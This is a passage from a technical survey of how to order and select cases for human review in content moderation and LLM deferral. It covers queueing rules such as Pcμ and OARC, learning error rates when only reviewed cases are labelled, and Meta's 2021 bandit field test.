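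Suppose a reviewer can finish 20 cases of either kind an hour, and 15 spreading posts arrive each hour. A spreading post's holding cost starts at zero and rises by 1 for every minute it waits, while spam has a constant holding cost of 30. The generalised rule puts a spreading post ahead of spam after 30 minutes. The average look-ahead is 1/(20 − 15) of an hour, or 12 minutes, so LookAhead moves the post ahead after 18 minutes. If the review and arrival rates were both a hundred times as high, the look-ahead would be about seven seconds, and the two rules would move the post ahead at nearly the same time.

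Gurushankar and colleagues prove that LookAhead is the best policy among policies that score each case by its type and age and review cases of the same type in order of arrival. They don't know how much better a more complicated policy could do.

### When cases lapse

Most posts eventually stop attracting views, so they stop causing harm whether or not anyone reviews them. Suppose a news clip causes 10 units of harm a minute and attracts views for 10 minutes on average, while a video with false medical advice causes 3 units a minute for 100 minutes on average. Both take equally long to review. A five-minute delay adds about 39 units of harm if the clip waits and 15 if the medical video waits, so the clip should go first if a reviewer will get to both. If there is time for only one, the reviewer should choose the medical video, because leaving it up causes 300 units of harm, compared with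 100 for the clip.

The *cμ/θ rule* is for an overloaded queue. If a case lapses at rate θ, it lasts 1/θ minutes on average, so its expected remaining harm is *h*/θ. Multiplying by μ gives the harm prevented per minute of review, the same ratio as in the knapsack problem. According to *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), the rule is asymptotically optimal if each case has a constant holding cost until it lapses and the time until it lapses is exponentially distributed.

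None of these rules fits content moderation well. Makhijani and colleagues point out that views don't follow a convex curve and that the platform learns a post's severity only when someone reviews it. Views also arrive one at a time, so a platform has to count them over some window to estimate the current rate, and the theory doesn't determine how long that window should be.

### When the software only predicts the type of case

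A platform that sorts waiting posts into types usually relies on a classifier, which makes mistakes. When a harmful post lands in the benign queue, delaying its review does more harm than delaying the posts around it, and it may also take longer to review.

Lee and colleagues correct for this with the *Pcμ rule*. The platform first measures the classifier's *confusion matrix*, which gives the share of each true type that the classifier assigns to each predicted type. It uses these shares to work out the mix of true types within each predicted type, then averages holding cost and review time over that mix. When a reviewer is free, the platform divides each predicted type's average holding cost, at the age of its oldest waiting case, by its average review time. The reviewer takes the oldest case from the type with the highest result.

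For example, suppose 30% of posts are benign and 70% are harmful, the proportions Lee and colleagues use in an illustration. A benign post takes one minute to review and a harmful post takes two. Each minute of waiting adds 1 to the holding cost for a benign post and 10 for a harmful one. Suppose also that the classifier mistakes 20% of the harmful posts for benign ones and makes no other errors. Of every 100 posts that arrive, the benign queue then receives 30 benign and 14 harmful posts.

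| | Predicted benign | Predicted harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is truly harmful | 32% | 100% |
| Rise in average holding cost per minute of waiting | 3.9 | 10 |
| Average review time in minutes | 1.3 | 2 |
| Priority per minute of waiting, Pcμ | 2.9 | 5 |
| Priority per minute of waiting, if predictions were correct | 0.76 | 5 |

The naive rule in the last row assigns every post in the benign queue the cost of a benign post. Under this rule, a reviewer takes a post from the benign queue first only once it has waited 6.6 times as long as one in the harmful queue, compared with 1.7 times under Pcμ.

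As the workload approaches reviewers' full capacity, the harm from waiting is 89% greater under the naive rule than with a perfect classifier. Pcμ reduces this excess to 37%. The rest comes from classification errors, because changing the order of the two queues cannot separate the 14 harmful posts from the 30 benign ones.

The best share of waiting work to keep in the benign queue can fall and then rise as the classifier makes more errors. With no errors, the best share is 52%. If the classifier misplaces 10% of harmful posts, the share falls to 43%, because a few harmful posts in the benign queue make delay there much more harmful. If it misplaces half of them, the share rises to 65%, because so few posts then reach the harmful queue that even a small amount of waiting work there would mean a long delay for each.

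Lee and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, no policy does better than Pcμ in this limit. Cases must arrive in a single stream and go at random to reviewers, who each have a separate queue. The delay cost of each type must be strongly convex, and the platform must know the arrival rates, review times and confusion matrix. An estimate of the matrix from past reviews may be biased, because reviewers see only some cases.

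### A test against reinforcement learning

An operator could also let software learn an order by trial and error. Lee and colleagues compared Pcμ with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to predict the future cost of each possible choice. They used real comments on online articles that crowd workers had labelled as toxic or not. Each comment mentioned one of five groups, so group and toxicity together gave ten types of case. They assumed the group was known and predicted toxicity with a fine-tuned language model, which was right about 88% of the time on average but only 55% of the time on its worst type.

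The arrivals, review times and delay costs were simulated. Lee and colleagues trained the neural network with 672 different settings, and the average cost varied widely among them. The lowest was 7.98, the 10th percentile was 9.79 and the 90th percentile was 60.46.

They then compared the best of the 672 neural networks with Pcμ, measuring excess cost relative to a rule that knew every comment's true type. Pcμ's excess cost was about 30% smaller than the naive rule's and 60% to 70% smaller than the neural network's, so the naive rule also beat the neural network.

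This result reflects the difficulty of training such networks more than the limits of what they can achieve, and Lee and colleagues expect that more engineering would improve them. The simulation also used the convex costs and known rates for which they had designed Pcμ. Pcμ still outperformed the naive rule when they changed the arrival and review rates without giving the scheduler the new rates, and when they gave non-toxic comments a delay cost that did not meet the conditions of the proof.

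### Choosing a classifier, a filter and a number of reviewers

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can lead to very different waiting costs. In the two-type example, the classifier that puts 14 harmful posts out of every 100 arrivals in the benign queue is 86% accurate and raises the waiting cost by 37% under Pcμ. A classifier that instead puts 14 benign posts in the harmful queue is also 86% accurate, but raises the waiting cost by only 18%.

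Lee and colleagues give a formula for this increase when delay costs are quadratic, so an operator can compare classifiers without simulating the queue. They fine-tuned 500 versions of their language model. Among versions with an accuracy between 80% and 85%, waiting cost differed by up to 15% to 20%, and some less accurate versions had lower costs than more accurate ones. They also simulated a few classifiers and thresholds, and the formula ranked these in the same order as the simulation did. However, choosing the best of the 500 by this formula reduced the calculated cost by only 2% to 3% compared with conventional training methods.

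The same approach can help decide how many posts to send to people and how many reviewers to hire. Suppose 1,000 posts arrive each hour, of which 100 are toxic and take three minutes each to review and 900 are safe and take one minute each. Reviewing all of them takes 5 + 15 = 20 reviewers. A filter that skips 60% of the safe posts and 5% of the toxic ones sends reviewers 95 toxic and 360 safe posts, which take 4.75 + 6 = 10.75 reviewers. Each hour, the filter saves 9.25 reviewer-hours and leaves five more toxic posts on the platform. Setting aside delays and reviewers' mistakes, the filter is worthwhile if catching a toxic post is worth less than 1.85 hours of reviewer time.

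A stricter filter also changes the mix of posts in the queue, which affects the cost of waiting. Lee and colleagues therefore search for the filter and toxicity thresholds that minimise the sum of filtering, hiring, misclassification and delay costs. In their experiments, choosing a design by standard measures of prediction quality gave the lowest total cost only when filtering or hiring costs dominated.

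In their model, there are just enough reviewers to handle the expected workload. That works for a shift, but a queue that never closes needs spare capacity, because delays rise steeply when reviewers are busy nearly all the time.

### Waiting to see what spreads

Even if the platform knows a post's type, it doesn't know how many people will see it, but it learns more with every hour the post is up. Gocmen and colleagues, in a version of their paper revised in August 2026, show that both the cμ rule and the cμ/θ rule can go wrong for this reason. In their example, one text post and one video arrive in every period, and there is time for one review. Harm depends on the kind of post:

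| Kind of post | Harm in first period | Harm in each of the next four periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Blue video | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Red video | 3 | 6 | 27 |

Half the videos are blue and half are red, but they look the same until their second period. A new video has a higher current cost than any text post (3 compared with 2), so the cμ rule selects it. Its expected remaining cost is also higher (15 compared with 10), so the cμ/θ rule selects it too. Under either rule, the platform reviews every new video and no text posts, and loses 10 units per period.

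It does better if it leaves each video up for one period. The reviewer then removes the video if it turns out to be red, and otherwise takes the new text post. Every video causes 3 units of harm, and half the text posts cause 10, so the average loss is 3 + 5 = 8 units per period. Waiting cuts the loss by 20% because reviewers don't spend time on blue videos that have already stopped doing harm.

### The cost of leaving a case one more period

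To turn this into a general rule, suppose the platform could buy reviews at a price *w* each. In every period, it can pay *w* to end the harm from a post or bear the holding cost *h* and decide again in the next period, when it knows more. Computer scientists call this a *ski-rental problem*, after the choice between buying skis and renting them for another day. If *V* is the lowest expected cost of a post, then

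*V*(now) = min{*w*, *h*(now) + expected *V*(next period)}

The second option, leaving the post for at least one more period, has cost *h*(now) + expected *V*(next period). Gocmen and colleagues use this cost as the post's index and review the posts with the highest index first. They call the method *OARC*, for "opportunity-adjusted remaining cost". The term *w* is the price of capacity per review instead of per minute.

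In the example, that price is 10. A new video causes 3 units of harm in its first period. If it is then red, the platform can review it at a price of 10 and avoid another 24 units of harm. The chance of red is 0.5, so the expected future cost is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

| Post | Current cost | Expected remaining cost | OARC index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red video in its second period | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| New text post | 2 | 10 | 10 |
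| New video | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Blue video in its second period | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index reproduces the better schedule. It also shows that no schedule can bring harm below 8 units per period. Suppose each review adds a charge of 10 units. Harm and charges then total at least 10 for a new text post and at least 8 for a new video, or at least 18 per period. The platform can do only one review per period, so charges account for at most 10 of that total and harm for at least 8.

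Ordering cases that change while they wait is a *restless bandit* problem, in which a decision maker can attend to only a few of many processes while the others keep changing. Computing the best policy for such problems is intractable in general, but Gocmen and colleagues prove that OARC comes close to it. If the numbers of arrivals and reviews both grow in proportion to *N*, OARC's extra loss grows at most like √*N*, apart from logarithmic factors. Total loss in an overloaded system grows like *N*, so the bound on OARC's relative shortfall is about a tenth as large for a platform a hundred times the size.

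The bound has a very large constant. If a post has at least a 10% chance of losing its audience in every period, √*N* is multiplied by more than six million times the highest holding cost, before the logarithmic factor. The theorem shows how the shortfall scales but doesn't show that it is small on any real platform. It also assumes that every post can lose its audience in any period, that arrival rates and reviewing capacity stay constant on average, and that the platform knows how likely posts are to spread. If the platform estimates the indices with some error, the guarantee weakens in proportion to that error. The theorem also assumes that every review takes one slot, so the index would need adjusting for cases that take very different amounts of time to review.

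### Rules that platforms use

Gocmen and colleagues compare OARC with three simpler rules from industry:

- *Violation probability* puts the posts most likely to break a rule first. LinkedIn has deployed it.
- *Velocity* multiplies that probability by the number of views in the last period, like the cμ rule. Gocmen and colleagues report that Meta has deployed it, citing the learning system of Avadhanula and colleagues.
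- *Predicted remaining views* multiplies the probability by a forecast of all future views, like the cμ/θ rule. It resembles Meta's integrity value without the severity. Makhijani and colleagues considered such a rule in Facebook's simulator, which doesn't show that Facebook used it.

OARC itself would be hard to run on billions of posts, so Gocmen and colleagues propose a simplified version, *HOARC*:

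index = violation probability × (views in last period + forecast of remaining views, capped)

The cap corresponds to the price *w*. If a post starts to spread quickly, the platform can still review it later, so the possibility of millions of views shouldn't count in full today. The forecasting model has to apply the cap to each possible outcome before averaging. HOARC is the same as velocity when the cap is zero and close to predicted remaining views when there is no cap.

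Four invented posts show how the rules differ. The cap is 20,000 views. Post C has a 1% chance of getting 5 million more views and otherwise gets none.

| Post | Violation probability | Views in last hour | Expected remaining views | Same, capped | Velocity | Predicted remaining views × probability | HOARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 90 | 450 | 540 |
| B | 0.5 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
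| C | 0.2 | 500 | 50,000 | 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 140 |
| D | 0.6 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 600 | 9,000 | 9,600 |

Each rule selects a different post. Violation probability selects A, which few people will see. Velocity selects B, although most of its audience has already seen it. Predicted remaining views selects C, which will probably never have another viewer. HOARC selects D. If C does start to spread, C's index will rise the next time the system calculates it.

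HOARC caps views at the same number for every post, which is a rough approximation. If a review is worth 10,000 violating views, the right cap is 20,000 views for a post with a 50% chance of breaking the rules and 1,000,000 for a post with a 1% chance. A single cap therefore ranks unlikely violations too low. None of these formulas includes severity, so a platform that handles both spam and violent extremism would have to multiply each index by the severity and the correction rate, and adjust the cap to match.

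Real review systems also divide their cases into separate lists. At Facebook in 2021, the system described by Makhijani and colleagues first chose a broad segment, then a queue within it that matched the reviewer's skills, and then a case. It could reorder cases as new information arrived. For reports that needed a fast answer, one formula they tested used the sum of a case's probability of being escalated and a term that grew with its waiting time. Giving the waiting term more weight reduced missed deadlines but slowed the response to escalated cases.

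One simulation compared two ways of choosing between three segments, A, B and C, where most of the valuable jobs were in A and C. Strict ranking finished all of A before starting B, and all of B before starting C. The alternative reserved 40% of reviews for B and used the rest for A and then C. With few reviewers, strict ranking prevented more harm because reviewers spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, the alternative did better because reviewers could reach C without finishing B first. Strictly ranking whole segments is therefore a poor substitute for comparing individual cases, although it gave jobs in A the shortest waits.

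### Simulations on YouTube view histories

Gocmen and colleagues tested HOARC on the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, whose totals ranged from 18 views to 509 million. They used half the videos to train the forecasting model and drew the simulated arrivals from the other half. About 100 videos joined the queue each day for 500 days, and reviewers could review 1% to 20% of them. The cap was 9.9 million views, which only 1% of the training videos exceeded.

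HOARC led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating videos than velocity or predicted remaining views, at every level of capacity. It matched either rule's result with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The percentage saving in hours is larger because each additional review goes to a less valuable video, so making up a small difference in views takes many extra reviews. Part of HOARC's advantage may come from easier forecasting, since the typical error on new videos was about 416,000 views with the cap and 1.9 million without it. A version given the actual future views did much better still, but no real forecast could match it because some uncertainty about a video's audience is unavoidable.

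This was a simulation that used real view histories, but the researchers generated the violation labels at random. They gave each video a violation probability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so about half the videos broke the rules. Violations are far rarer in many real queues. The labels were also unrelated to the views, whereas harmful posts may spread differently from harmless ones. The simulation counted every view of a violating video equally and assumed that reviewers made no mistakes.

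Additional simulations support the general result, but the size of the gain varies. HOARC generally did better on artificial view patterns for user posts and advertisements, though by less for advertisements. It also kept its advantage when the violation probabilities contained random errors. When those probabilities started out wrong and changed as evidence came in, the version that accounted for the changes did much better than those that didn't.

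A platform using HOARC would also need complete view histories to train its forecasts. It has them for posts it leaves up, but a post that reviewers remove gets no more views, so the platform never learns how far the post would have spread. If harmful posts spread faster than harmless ones, forecasts trained on the posts that stayed up will be too low for the posts that most need review.

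## Learning error rates when only reviewed cases are checked

The admission and scheduling rules need an error probability for each kind of case. An operator has to estimate it from past reviews, but the same rules determine which cases people review. Researchers call this situation *selective labels*, meaning that the correct answer (the *label*) becomes known only for reviewed cases.

### How a wrong estimate survives

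Suppose a new kind of scam post appears on a platform. Leaving one up causes 10 units of loss, reviewers correct every error they see, and each review takes time that could prevent 1 unit of loss elsewhere. Reviewing these posts is worthwhile if the software is wrong about more than 10% of them. It is actually wrong about 20%, but the platform doesn't know that. The platform reviews the first five posts and then continues only while errors make up more than 10% of the posts reviewed so far.

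The chance that the first five reviews find no error is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The estimated error rate is then zero, so the platform stops reviewing. It can also stop later, for example if the first ten posts contain only one error. Overall, it stops permanently about half the time. After that, it loses an average of 2 units on every post, compared with 1 unit for a review, and it collects no new labels that could correct the estimate.

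Further reviews tend to correct an estimate that is too high. If the true error rate were 5% and one of the first five posts was an error, the platform would keep reviewing, and the estimate would fall until the platform stopped. Estimates that stay wrong therefore tend to make a kind of case look safer than it is. Appeals and user reports label some unreviewed posts, but only those that someone complains about.

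The simplest remedy is to reserve some reviewer time for a random sample of all cases. Lykouris and Weng object that a fixed reserve can't adapt when case arrivals change, so it can waste reviewing capacity. Purely random sampling also uses reviewer time on kinds of cases whose error rates the platform already knows well.

### The second value of a review

The value of a review, *v*, includes only the loss prevented on the reviewed case. A review also provides information about similar cases, which can be worth more than the prevented loss.

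Suppose the platform thinks there is an 80% chance that the software is wrong about 2% of the new posts and a 20% chance that it is wrong about 20% of them. The expected error rate is 5.6%, so a review prevents 0.56 units on average and costs 1. By that measure, the platform should review none of these posts, since ten reviews would have a net cost of 4.4 units.

But if those ten reviews find two or more errors, the higher rate is much more likely, and the platform should keep reviewing. When the true rate is 20%, ten reviews find at least two errors 62% of the time. Reviewing later posts at that rate saves 1 unit each, so with 1,000 posts to come, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.62 × 1,000, or about 125 units. False alarms, in which the rate is really 2%, reduce this by at most about 10 units. With only 20 posts to come, the expected gain would be about 2.5 units, too little to justify the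 ten reviews.

A queue delays this information. In the earlier example of the admission rule BACID, one post arrived per period and an admitted post waited about 200 periods, so the platform would have to decide about 200 more posts before it learned anything from the first. Sending extra posts to reviewers to learn faster also lengthens the queue, which delays every later label.

### Acting on a pessimistic estimate

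In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the rule for deferring answers to experts depends on the backlog, and an algorithm called KL-PBD (PBD stands for "pessimistic Bellman deferral") learns the error rates. A language model attaches one of *K* confidence levels to each answer, but the operator doesn't know how accurate the answers are at each level. The operator finds out whether an answer was right only if it deferred the question and an expert has finished with it.

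For each level, KL-PBD computes a *lower confidence bound*, a figure that the true accuracy is very unlikely to fall below. It then applies the backlog-dependent rule as though the bound were the true accuracy. A level with few labels has a low bound, so the algorithm defers that level's answers and collects more labels.

Let *n* be the number of finished reviews at a level, *a* the share of those answers that were right, and *T* the total number of rounds, with at most one question in each. The bound is the smallest *q* for which

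*n* × kl(*a*, *q*) ≤ ln *T* + ln ln *T*

where kl(*a*, *q*) = *a* ln(*a*/*q*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*)). This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how surprising a share *a* of right answers would be if the true accuracy were *q*. If every reviewed answer was right, the bound is simply e^(−(ln *T* + ln ln *T*)/*n*). For 100,000 rounds, that gives:

| Finished reviews, all right | Lower bound on accuracy | Error rate that the rule assumes |
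|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 76% | 24% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% |
| 500 | 97% | 3% |

A lucky run of five reviews therefore can't stop the algorithm from learning. The backlog also affects when the algorithm explores. In the earlier example, the operator deferred an answer if its error probability exceeded 7% when no questions were waiting, or 27% when ten were waiting. With those cut-offs, KL-PBD would defer an answer from a level with 100 right answers out of 100 if the experts were idle, but return it if ten questions were waiting.

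Its actual cut-offs differ somewhat because the algorithm also uses the pessimistic accuracies to predict future deferrals. It overestimates how busy the queue will be, so it can return an answer that it should have deferred.

Concluding that a category isn't worth reviewing takes far more evidence when its errors are severe. In the running example, at a price of 0.19 per minute, violent extremism was worth reviewing if the software was wrong about at least 0.63% of cases. Under the same bound, concluding that the error rate is lower than that takes about 2,200 reviews without an error, or around nine days at ten cases an hour.

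### How much the learning costs

Regret here is the extra cost of not knowing the accuracies in advance. Let γ be the smallest distance between any level's accuracy and a cut-off that the best policy uses, ignoring exact ties. KL-PBD's regret grows at most in proportion to

*K* × log *T* / γ

This follows from how many labels it takes to tell two rates apart. If a level's accuracy is γ above the cut-off, it takes about log *T* / γ² labels to establish this with confidence. Each unnecessary deferral adds a loss proportional to γ, so the total loss per level is proportional to log *T* / γ.

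When γ is tiny, this bound is large, but each wrong choice adds little regret. Balancing the two gives a worst-case regret of about √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors. If *T* rises from 10,000 to a million, log *T* grows by half, √*T* grows tenfold, and the regret of a platform stuck with a wrong estimate grows a hundredfold.

The paper proves that no algorithm can do much better. Any algorithm that performs well whatever the true accuracies are must have regret of at least order log *T*, with the same dependence on small gaps. In the worst case, the lower bound matches √(*KT*) up to logarithmic factors.

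### Tests on exam questions

The experiments used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exams). Small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed was used as the confidence level. The simulated experts always gave the right answer and finished a question in 35% of rounds. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question.

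The table gives average regret over 100 runs of 100,000 questions. The greedy method uses the observed accuracy instead of the lower bound. The method in the last column never learns; it assumes that if 80% of the answers agree, the answer is right 80% of the time.

| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Trusting the agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
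| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

Learning was most useful on the medical questions, where the agreement score was nearly uninformative. Even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. On two of the mathematics tests, trusting the score did better than KL-PBD, which was so conservative that it deferred many cases unnecessarily. KL-PBD+, a less conservative version, had the lowest regret in all six tests, though the regret bounds above are for the original KL-PBD.

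An operator runs its system only once, so it can't rely on the greedy method's averages, which combine runs with very different outcomes. With a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on NuminaMath, the method's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs. The runs that deferred fewer questions generally did worse, which is the same problem as in the scam example.

Two other results show how scarce labels slow learning. Halfway through the GSM8K test, KL-PBD had 9,901 labels for the weaker Qwen3-0.6B but only 2,649 for the stronger Qwen3-4B, because it deferred fewer of the stronger model's answers. It was therefore still deferring answers from Qwen3-4B that it should have returned. In a separate simulation where a wrong answer carried a penalty of 2, raising the fee for a deferral from 0 to 1 cut the share of deferred questions from 49% to 19% and raised regret from 72 to 432. At a fee of 3, regret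 was zero because deferring was never worthwhile and there was nothing to learn.

### When labels also change the automated decision

KL-PBD's language model stays the same regardless of the labels. On a social platform, labels have a further use because they can change how the software handles later posts.

In the running example, a review must prevent at least 0.19 units of loss a minute to be worthwhile. Reviews of misleading claims never reach that threshold, because they would prevent only 0.18 units a minute even if the software were wrong about every claim. But suppose both kinds of error had a severity of 3, and the platform learned that the software was wrong about 60% of these claims. It could then reverse the automated decision on all 50 claims an hour, cutting the hourly loss from 90 to 60 units without using any reviewer time. Those 30 units are about 40% of the loss that all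 the reviewers prevent in an hour.

Lykouris and Weng show that a standard learning method, *optimism*, misses this benefit. Optimism replaces each unknown loss with the highest value still plausible, so that little-known kinds of post get more reviews. They apply it to BACID, which admits a post for review if the weighted loss that the review would avoid is at least the number of similar posts waiting.

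The counterexample has two kinds of post. A text post is harmful half the time and a video 95% of the time, but a video attracts views for only 1/96 as long. The platform knows the odds for texts but not for videos. Videos are so short-lived that reviewing one seems less valuable than reviewing a text, even under the most pessimistic estimate of the harm videos do. The queue of texts stays longer than the queue of videos, and reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue, so with a probability of at least 1 − 2/*T*, they never review a video. Without any labels for videos, the software leaves them all up and is wrong 95% of the time, whereas removing them all would be wrong only 5% of the time.

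Reviewing texts first is correct if only the current post is considered. If a harmful or wrongly removed video causes 1 unit of loss over its lifetime, reviewing a text prevents 0.5 × 96 = 48 units and reviewing a video prevents at most 1. But labeling a single video "harmful" would make the software start removing videos, which would prevent 0.9 units of loss on each later one. After 54 more videos, that label would have prevented more loss than reviewing a text.

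### A queue for one post

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm OLBACID keeps the optimistic rule and adds a second queue for posts whose labels would improve the automated decision. A post enters this queue if two conditions hold:

- the platform can't yet tell whether posts of that kind are harmful or harmless on average, because the range of plausible averages extends clearly to both sides of zero;
- the queue is empty.

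Reviewers always take the post in this queue first. The queue never holds more than one post, so posts sent for labeling can't overwhelm them. In the counterexample, reviewers would need to see roughly 110 videos in the first 100,000 periods to settle the question, and videos would then stop entering the queue.

"Clearly to both sides of zero" means by more than a small margin on each side. OLBACID sets this margin at 1/√(*K* × longest lifetime), where *K* is the number of kinds of post. Without it, reviewers could spend unlimited time on kinds that are almost equally harmful and harmless, even though keeping or removing them makes little difference.

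OLBACID's average regret is at most of order

√(*K* × longest lifetime) + *K* × longest lifetime / √*T*

plus terms that shrink faster as *T* grows. The first part is BACID's regret with known losses, and the rest is the price of learning. How soon that price becomes negligible depends on how clear the cases are. With few kinds of post, all of them clearly harmful or clearly harmless on average, it takes about as many periods as the longest lifetime. If some are close to neutral, it can take that number to the power of 1.5. On a platform where 10,000 posts arrive each day, one per period, and each attracts views for a day, that is the difference between one day and 100 days, ignoring constants and logarithms.

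### Thousands of kinds of post

A platform that describes posts by their wording and images has thousands of narrow kinds, some of which may appear only once. With *K* = 10,000 kinds and a longest lifetime of 10,000 periods, √(*K* × longest lifetime) is 10,000, and leaving every decision to the software could not produce much more regret than that.

Lykouris and Weng's third algorithm, COLBACID, removes the dependence on *K* partly by assuming that the expected losses from keeping and removing a post are each a weighted sum of *d* measured features. The unknown weights are the same for every post, so a label for one post provides information about all posts that share some of its features, including kinds that no reviewer has seen.

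It counts waiting posts in broader groups of kinds that take about equally long to review, because a single count of all waiting posts would overstate the delay that a quick case causes. Within each group, reviewers take posts in order of arrival, so only a limited number of recent labels can be missing at any time.

With *G* groups, the main terms in the regret bound are

√(*G* × longest lifetime) + longest lifetime × (Δ + *d* × √(*G*/*T*))

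where Δ is the largest difference in review speed within a group. With ten groups, the first term in the example falls from 10,000 to about 316. Fewer groups make that term smaller but increase Δ. If review speeds vary continuously, the best balance gives regret of order (longest lifetime)^(2/3) once the learning is done, or about 464 in the example.

This approach depends heavily on the assumption about features. If a new kind of scam has the same features as harmless advertisements, labels for the advertisements will make the platform wrongly confident about the scam.

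### Meta's bandit

Meta used a learning system of this type in its review queue in 2021. Avadhanula and colleagues describe it as a *bandit* algorithm. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), which a gambler learns about only by playing. Meta likewise learned how severe a post was only by having someone review it.

Meta had many *risk models*, each scoring posts for one type of violation. Some were built from reviewers' past decisions, and others were simple rules that looked for certain phrases. The models' scores weren't comparable. At first Meta gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewer time. It then moved to a single model for all violations, called WPIE, which was better overall but less precise on some types than the specialised models.

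The bandit puts the specialised models' scores on a common scale. It divides each model's scores into ranges and uses reviewed posts to estimate the severity per unit of score in each range. Suppose a post scores 0.8 for hate speech and 0.5 for nudity, and past reviews found a severity per unit of 2 for that range of hate speech scores and 10 for that range of nudity scores. The predicted severities are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the system uses the higher one. It combines this with predicted views to get the post's integrity value, and prioritises the posts whose value is changing fastest.

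Each estimate also includes a bonus for uncertainty, as in other optimistic methods. The bonus halves when the number of labels at similar scores quadruples. A new risk model starts with a large bonus, so reviewers soon see some of the posts it flags. After the 2021 European football championship final, people used certain emojis in racist comments about Black players. Meta added a rule that flagged posts that both used these emojis and discussed football, and the bandit learned from reviews how much weight to give the rule.

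The system updates its estimates every five minutes and gives older labels exponentially less weight. If the weight fell by 1% an hour, a label would lose half its weight in about 69 hours. Discounting also offers a way out of the trap, because when nobody has reviewed posts from some model recently, the evidence about it shrinks and the bonus should grow until reviewers look at its posts again.

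According to Lykouris and Weng, Meta's bandit relies only on optimism, in the form of an uncertainty bonus. This matters less in Meta's formulation, where an unreviewed post stays up, so labels can't change the automated decision. But Meta also removes some posts automatically and trains risk models on reviewers' decisions, and the bonus doesn't account for what a label contributes to those removals or models.

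### The field test

From 9 to 20 August 2021, Avadhanula and colleagues compared the bandit with WPIE in a randomised A/B test across many language and regional markets. Reviewers completed 963,908 jobs under the bandit and 1,184,526 under WPIE. With the same reviewer capacity, total integrity value was 13% higher under the bandit (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to achieve the same integrity value.

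The interval barely excludes zero, and its upper end is nearly twice the estimate. If the hours saved were proportional to the gain, they would range from about 54,000 to 1.5 million a year. The 780,000 hours seem to cover only some of Meta's queues. If 15,000 reviewers each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would work 30 million hours in total. 780,000 is 2.6% of that, and 2.6% more reviewing seems unlikely to yield 13% more value.

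Integrity value is Meta's own measure, and the bandit was designed to maximise it. The measure depends on Meta's forecasts of views and its severity table, so the test doesn't show that people saw 13% less harmful content. It also treats every reviewer's decision as correct. The bandit group completed 19% fewer jobs, which Avadhanula and colleagues don't explain. Perhaps the bandit chose posts that took longer to review.

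The test compared two whole systems, so it can't separate the benefit of exploration from the benefit of combining many specialised models. Also testing the bandit without its uncertainty bonus would have separated them. Meta also dropped three markets (Dari, Pashto and Urdu) midway because of world events. Violations were probably changing fastest in those markets, and fast change was the main reason for building the system.

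The result is five years old but still unusual in this field, because real reviewers handled real posts.

### Budgets, abstention and changing experts

*Bandits with knapsacks* is one of several related lines of research that solve part of this problem. The decision maker has a fixed budget and learns how valuable a case is, and how much of the budget it uses, only after accepting it. The usual method learns how much a unit of budget is worth and makes optimistic estimates of unknown case values. Cases can differ in severity, but the standard version assumes they come from one unchanging distribution. Lykouris and Weng argue that this approach doesn't suit a review team. The team's capacity depends on a queue that keeps changing, so a unit of budget isn't worth the same amount throughout, and optimism ignores the effect of labels on the automated decision.

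*To Defer or Not to Defer?* compares its setting with two others. The first is online deferral under a total consultation budget, which a 2024 paper by Reid and others studies (not the Reid of the Australian report on AI agents). In that setting the system also gets feedback on its automated predictions, so it can recover from an unlucky start. The second is *online selective classification*, in which labels arrive only for cases the software does not answer. This setting has the full selective-labels problem but no queue, and its guarantees balance errors against the number of labels while treating mild and severe errors alike.

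*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studies a system that either answers each case itself or defers to an expert, where the available experts change from case to case. The system sees the result only for the option it chose, so when it answers a case itself, it learns nothing about how the experts would have done. The cases may arrive in any order, even one picked by an opponent, but the relation between a case and its correct answer stays fixed.

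*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies experts whose mistakes are predictable. Suppose a weather forecaster is three degrees too high on average, and the remaining random error has an average square of 1. The forecaster's average squared error is then 9 + 1 = 10. If the system's own forecast has an average squared error of 4 and asking the forecaster adds a penalty of 1, asking seems useless, because the total is 11. But if the system subtracts three degrees from the forecaster's answer, the total falls to 1 + 1 = 2.

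The system has to learn this correction from the answers it requests. Early on, the correction is still poor, so the expert looks worse than it will eventually be, and the system may stop asking too soon. This resembles the scam example, with the expert in place of the scam posts. When deciding whom to ask, Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm allows for the correction still being imperfect, and its regret grows at most like √*T* × log *T*. But in their setting the true outcome becomes known in every round, as it does with the weather, so the system always learns how good its own forecasts were, whereas a platform doesn't learn whether it was right about a post it leaves unreviewed.

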